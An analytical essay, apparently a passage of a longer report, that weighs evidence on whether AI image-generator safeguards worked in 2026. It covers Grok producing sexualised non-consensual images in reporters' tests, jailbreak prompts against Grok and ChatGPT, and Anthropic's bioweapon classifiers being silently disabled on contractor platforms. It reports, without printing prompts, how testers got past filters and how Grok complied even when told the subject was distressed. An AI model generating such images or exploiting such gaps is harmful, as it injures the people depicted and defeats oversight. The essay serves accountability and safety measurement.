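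The 2,000 conversations are weaker evidence about the January 14 restrictions than they look. AI Forensics doesn't explain in the brief how it chose them or when they took place, so some may predate the change. Grok also permits nudity of invented adults, so a high share of nudity doesn't by itself show that a safeguard failed. The deepfakes and the apparent minors are the worrying part, but the brief gives no count of either.

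After X announced new limits on Grok, nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with a series of prompts, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the six men and three women, in the US and the UK, uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the person was a colleague, a friend or a stranger who hadn't consented.

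From January 14 to 16, Grok produced the sexualised image in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the image would be used to degrade them. One reporter said that a colleague had been abused as a child and would be embarrassed. Grok produced the image anyway, and continued to comply after the reporter said the man was crying.

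The reporters sent a second batch from January 27 to 28, and Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts. The compliance rate had fallen from 82% to 67%, which might be progress. But with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 32, and it assumes the two batches were equally demanding. X and xAI didn't say whether they had changed anything between the batches.

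Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but only seven of those times did it return a message calling the request inappropriate. In the other 17 cases, it gave no answer, returned a generic error or generated an image of someone else. A filter may have caused some of these failures, but others could have been ordinary faults, so counting all 24 as refusals could overstate how often Grok refused.

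X and xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on January 14 they had extended their block on sexualised deepfakes to all users on every route. Reuters' first batch began the same day, so the change may not have reached everyone yet. But that doesn't explain the results of the second batch, two weeks later. More likely, the block missed most of these requests, or the companies defined a sexualised deepfake more narrowly than Reuters did. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. Refusing was clearly possible, since OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical prompt.

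The Verge found a gap that a test with only female subjects would have missed. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how a Verge reporter uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to take his clothes off. Grok did so for free in the app, in the chat inside X and on the website, where he didn't need an account. The Reuters reporters also succeeded with pictures of men. The filters may have been better at recognising women, or the company may have concentrated on the complaints it was getting.

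NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Under Fire* reports that an NBC News review in the spring found dozens of sexualised, non-consensual images that users had shared publicly on X in the previous month, and that users had worked out new ways around the safeguards. X's safety team replied that it prohibits people from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes, which X already had a rule against in December.

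In June, WIRED reviewed public links to material made with Grok Imagine, the image and video generator. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the WIRED journalists went through hundreds of links and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of women who hadn't consented, including celebrities and a member of Congress. The site hid when users had made them. Some links had appeared on X only days earlier, which suggests recent use, but an old video can get a new link, so the review can't establish how well the safeguards were working in June.

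WIRED also tried problematic prompts on other products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them. Gemini, which had refused every prompt in Reuters' test, refused one and produced an image for another. This is a good reason not to treat any company's clean record in one test as permanent, though it doesn't mean Gemini got worse, because the two tests used different prompts.

After WIRED asked xAI and X for comment, the material disappeared from Grok's site and X took down the corresponding posts. Removing the videos helped the people in them, but it doesn't stop anyone from making such videos again, and it leaves the next tester with less to examine.

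In July the AI security startup Mindgard reported that a short prompt could get Grok to produce images of nude women or bloody body parts, even though the prompt didn't ask for them. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the prompt still worked for Mindgard's researchers the weekend before publication, according to a video they shared. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

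Both accounts can be true, since a prompt that works only some of the time may fail for one reporter. Mindgard could have settled this by publishing how many attempts it made and how many worked. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, also said that people could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people, but this was a prediction, and Axios noted that Grok's images looked more stylised than ChatGPT's. The July test therefore shows that a filter on explicit content sometimes failed, but not that strangers could still undress people in photos as they had in January. The test was also almost five months old by December.

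### Fewer public posts, and what people made elsewhere

Most of the evidence indicates that misuse of Grok on X declined. AI Forensics measured a drop, Reuters observed that Grok's public account was no longer producing images on the same scale, and researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. IBTimes UK also reports that users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation. These complaints are indirect evidence that the safeguards had some effect, since people trying to misuse a product have no reason to overstate how well its safeguards work, though some of those complaining may only have wanted pictures of invented adults.

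It is harder to say why the posts declined. Social Media Today attributes the slowdown to the rule that limited image generation to paying users. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* had predicted that the requests would "probably peter out" anyway as people lost interest and removals caught up. It also noted that a sizeable share of the visible feed seemed to come from adult content creators asking Grok to undress their own pictures for attention. If those creators left when the attention faded, their departure would have lowered the post count without reducing the number of victims.

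AI Forensics has data that could help separate these explanations. Verified accounts made 22% of the images in its sample before the payment rule and nearly all of them afterwards, so researchers could compare only verified users' images from the two periods. If over half of those images had shown people in minimal clothing in December, and under 10% did in mid-January, a change in who was using @Grok wouldn't explain the drop. Daily figures would help show whether the trend was fading or a new filter had caused the drop, because interest usually declines over days or weeks, while a filter can cut the numbers within hours. X has complete records and could easily do both analyses.

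X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that its actions had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". It gave no starting number, so the Commissioner couldn't tell how many were left. If the starting point was CCDH's 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, half would still be about 136,000 a day. If X counted only confirmed violations of its rules, the remaining number could be a tiny fraction of that. X reported a smaller drop than AI Forensics, which found that the share of sexualised images had fallen by at least four fifths. The two probably measured different things.

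X also said that, as of March 6, it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. That count includes only posts that someone noticed and reported, and that a moderator agreed to remove. If reports fall after a fix, there may be fewer images, or victims may have given up on reporting them.

There is no figure for the separate app and website. xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to break down how many harmful deepfakes people had made there. AI Forensics and WIRED both found far more explicit material there than @Grok had been posting. Users may have moved there after the restrictions, but nobody had properly measured the app and website beforehand. Some explicit content was already there, since WIRED and AI Forensics had described it in a report on January 7.

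A drop in public posts still helps the people in the photos. In January, a woman could find a fake nude of herself under her own picture, where her colleagues would see it. An image in a stranger's private chat humiliates her less, at least until the stranger shares it. But she can't find, report or count that image, so the public numbers will make her situation look better than it is.

The companies have promised the Commissioner an annual audit by an independent third party until the problem is fully resolved. Each audit is to cover all three routes and include statistics on how well the safeguards work. The companies also promised quarterly reports with metrics. These audits and reports would be much better evidence than any of the tests above, provided xAI first finds a way to count what happens in its own app. The companies have to give the results to the regulator, but they did not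 promise to publish them.

### ChatGPT's images and a disputed fix

In May 2026 Mindgard told OpenAI that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT produce gruesome and sexualised pictures, and received an automated reply, according to the BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard's researchers believe somebody then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the block.

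The BBC contacted OpenAI before publishing the story in June. OpenAI said it had investigated and "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard tried again and reported that small changes were enough to get disturbing images. Mindgard had also told OpenAI about an earlier problem, in which ChatGPT could produce nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that too, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image that they said they had made another way.

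BBC reporters saw some of the images, including one of a young woman tied up and gagged. They also saw how the researchers prompted the chatbot, so it is hard to doubt that the prompt worked at some point. The people in the newer set were invented adults, so the harm is different from that in the Grok case. Neither the BBC nor OpenAI reported how often the prompt worked. Mindgard, whose business is finding weaknesses in AI systems, gains from a dramatic example whether it took two attempts or two hundred. OpenAI's statement supports the claim that it deployed something, but neither company offered evidence on how many people had used the prompt or how many fewer could use it afterwards.

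The dispute depends partly on what OpenAI meant by "this type of prompt". If it blocked the original wording and close variants, the statement was true but the fix was narrow. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and wasn't involved in the research, called the task "a game of cat and mouse". That is a fair description of filtering, but it can also become an excuse for not measuring whether a fix works. A company can't promise that no wording will ever work, but it can report that a prompt used to succeed in, say, 40% of attempts and that new paraphrases now succeed in 2%.

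After the announcement, Mindgard tested the repair instead of leaving readers to take OpenAI's word for it. More researchers should do this. The following month, Mindgard tried the prompt on Grok and it worked there too, so the weakness wasn't unique to OpenAI.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

All these tests look for users who get around a safeguard, but a safeguard can also stop working without anyone attacking it. Anthropic disclosed such a case in its Risk Report of August 14, 2026, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

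Anthropic uses classifiers to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with this protection in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and the outside vendors that vetted them had often done so poorly. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

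A setting meant only for internal use caused the failure. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that should have revealed the failure, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent through the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have been put to harmless or harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

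As far as anyone can tell, this was a near miss. A model searched all the transcripts, but staff read only the ones it flagged, so they couldn't tell what it had missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would have given them at least a rough idea.

Outsiders retesting the product would never have found this gap, because the public version of Claude had working classifiers throughout those eleven months. Anthropic's own risk assessment of February 2026 also missed it, because the company hadn't considered that misuse could happen on the contractors' platforms. Anthropic has since changed its rating for February from "very low" risk to "low". Retests of "every route into the product" therefore have to include the routes that customers don't see.

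Two simple checks might have caught it much sooner. One is to send a known harmful request through each route every day and raise an alarm if the filter doesn't block it. The other is to notice when the classifier stops flagging anything. The 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or the deliberate attack exercises, average three or four a day over eleven months. If the classifier would have flagged roughly the same ones, a week without a flag should have looked suspicious. Both checks would miss a route that everyone had forgotten, so they depend on a complete list of routes.

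After the episode, Anthropic wrote that it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In April, the company learned through an outside tip of a second failure, which had lasted several weeks on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without the biological filters for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

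### Did the companies act on their own?

A company that fixes its product only when reporters ask about it may let the safeguards lapse once they lose interest. In several of these cases, publicity seems to have prompted the changes. OpenAI did more about Mindgard's prompt after the BBC contacted it than it had in May. Sexualised videos disappeared from Grok's site after WIRED asked questions. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said X and xAI introduced new measures after the issue came to public attention and during the Office's investigation.

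The sequence is suggestive, but it can't establish the cause. Between January 2 and January 14, French authorities opened an investigation, AI Forensics and WIRED published findings, the European Commission ordered X to preserve documents, two countries blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California opened cases. A safeguard finished on any day in that period would have come within three days of some outside event. A change the companies had planned since December 28 would look the same on a timeline as one Ofcom forced on them.

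Pressure and repairs can also have a common cause. The pictures were on a public website, so they alarmed regulators, journalists and presumably some of xAI's own staff in the same week. Pressure may also determine the timing of a change but have little effect on its content. An engineer might argue for a filter for a month and get approval only when a regulator writes to the company. OpenAI's police referral criteria may be an example, because the company says it began revising them before the Tumbler Ridge shooting made them notorious.

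News coverage also exaggerates the role of the news. Journalists report the fixes a company makes after they call, but outsiders usually don't hear about weaknesses that staff find themselves and repair within days. The cases outsiders know about are therefore mostly ones in which outsiders were involved.

Pressure from inside a company doesn't always favour safety either. Indicator cites a CNN report that the surge of abuse followed a meeting in which Elon Musk expressed frustration about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation. That sequence doesn't prove that the meeting caused the surge, just as it wouldn't prove that pressure had caused a safety improvement. But an internal review is a weak safeguard, however good its findings, if the reviewers can't overrule the chief executive.

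Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether a company added a safeguard on its own initiative or under pressure. They might include a proposal for a filter dated before the first news story, or a message about having to ship something before Ofcom's deadline. Lawsuits may make some of these documents public. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in a May filing that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok, so it has a strong financial reason to keep the safeguards working. But it hasn't withdrawn Grok's more permissive modes, even though it listed non-consensual imagery among their risks in the same filing.

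Anthropic published the lapse itself, in a recurring report that also corrected the company's earlier rating. But the related problem with the contractors' access was revealed by an outside tip. Repeated checks seem to have mattered more than where the first warning came from. OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report and the audits that X and xAI have promised Canada could provide such checks, if they include failure rates and the companies keep the measurements comparable from one report to the next.

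Outsiders can see who discovers the next failure, even without access to a company's internal messages. If an update weakens a filter on xAI's image generator and the company discloses this, with dates and numbers, before a reporter or researcher notices, its monitoring is probably at least partly effective. So far, people outside xAI have brought the failures of Grok's image safeguards to public attention.
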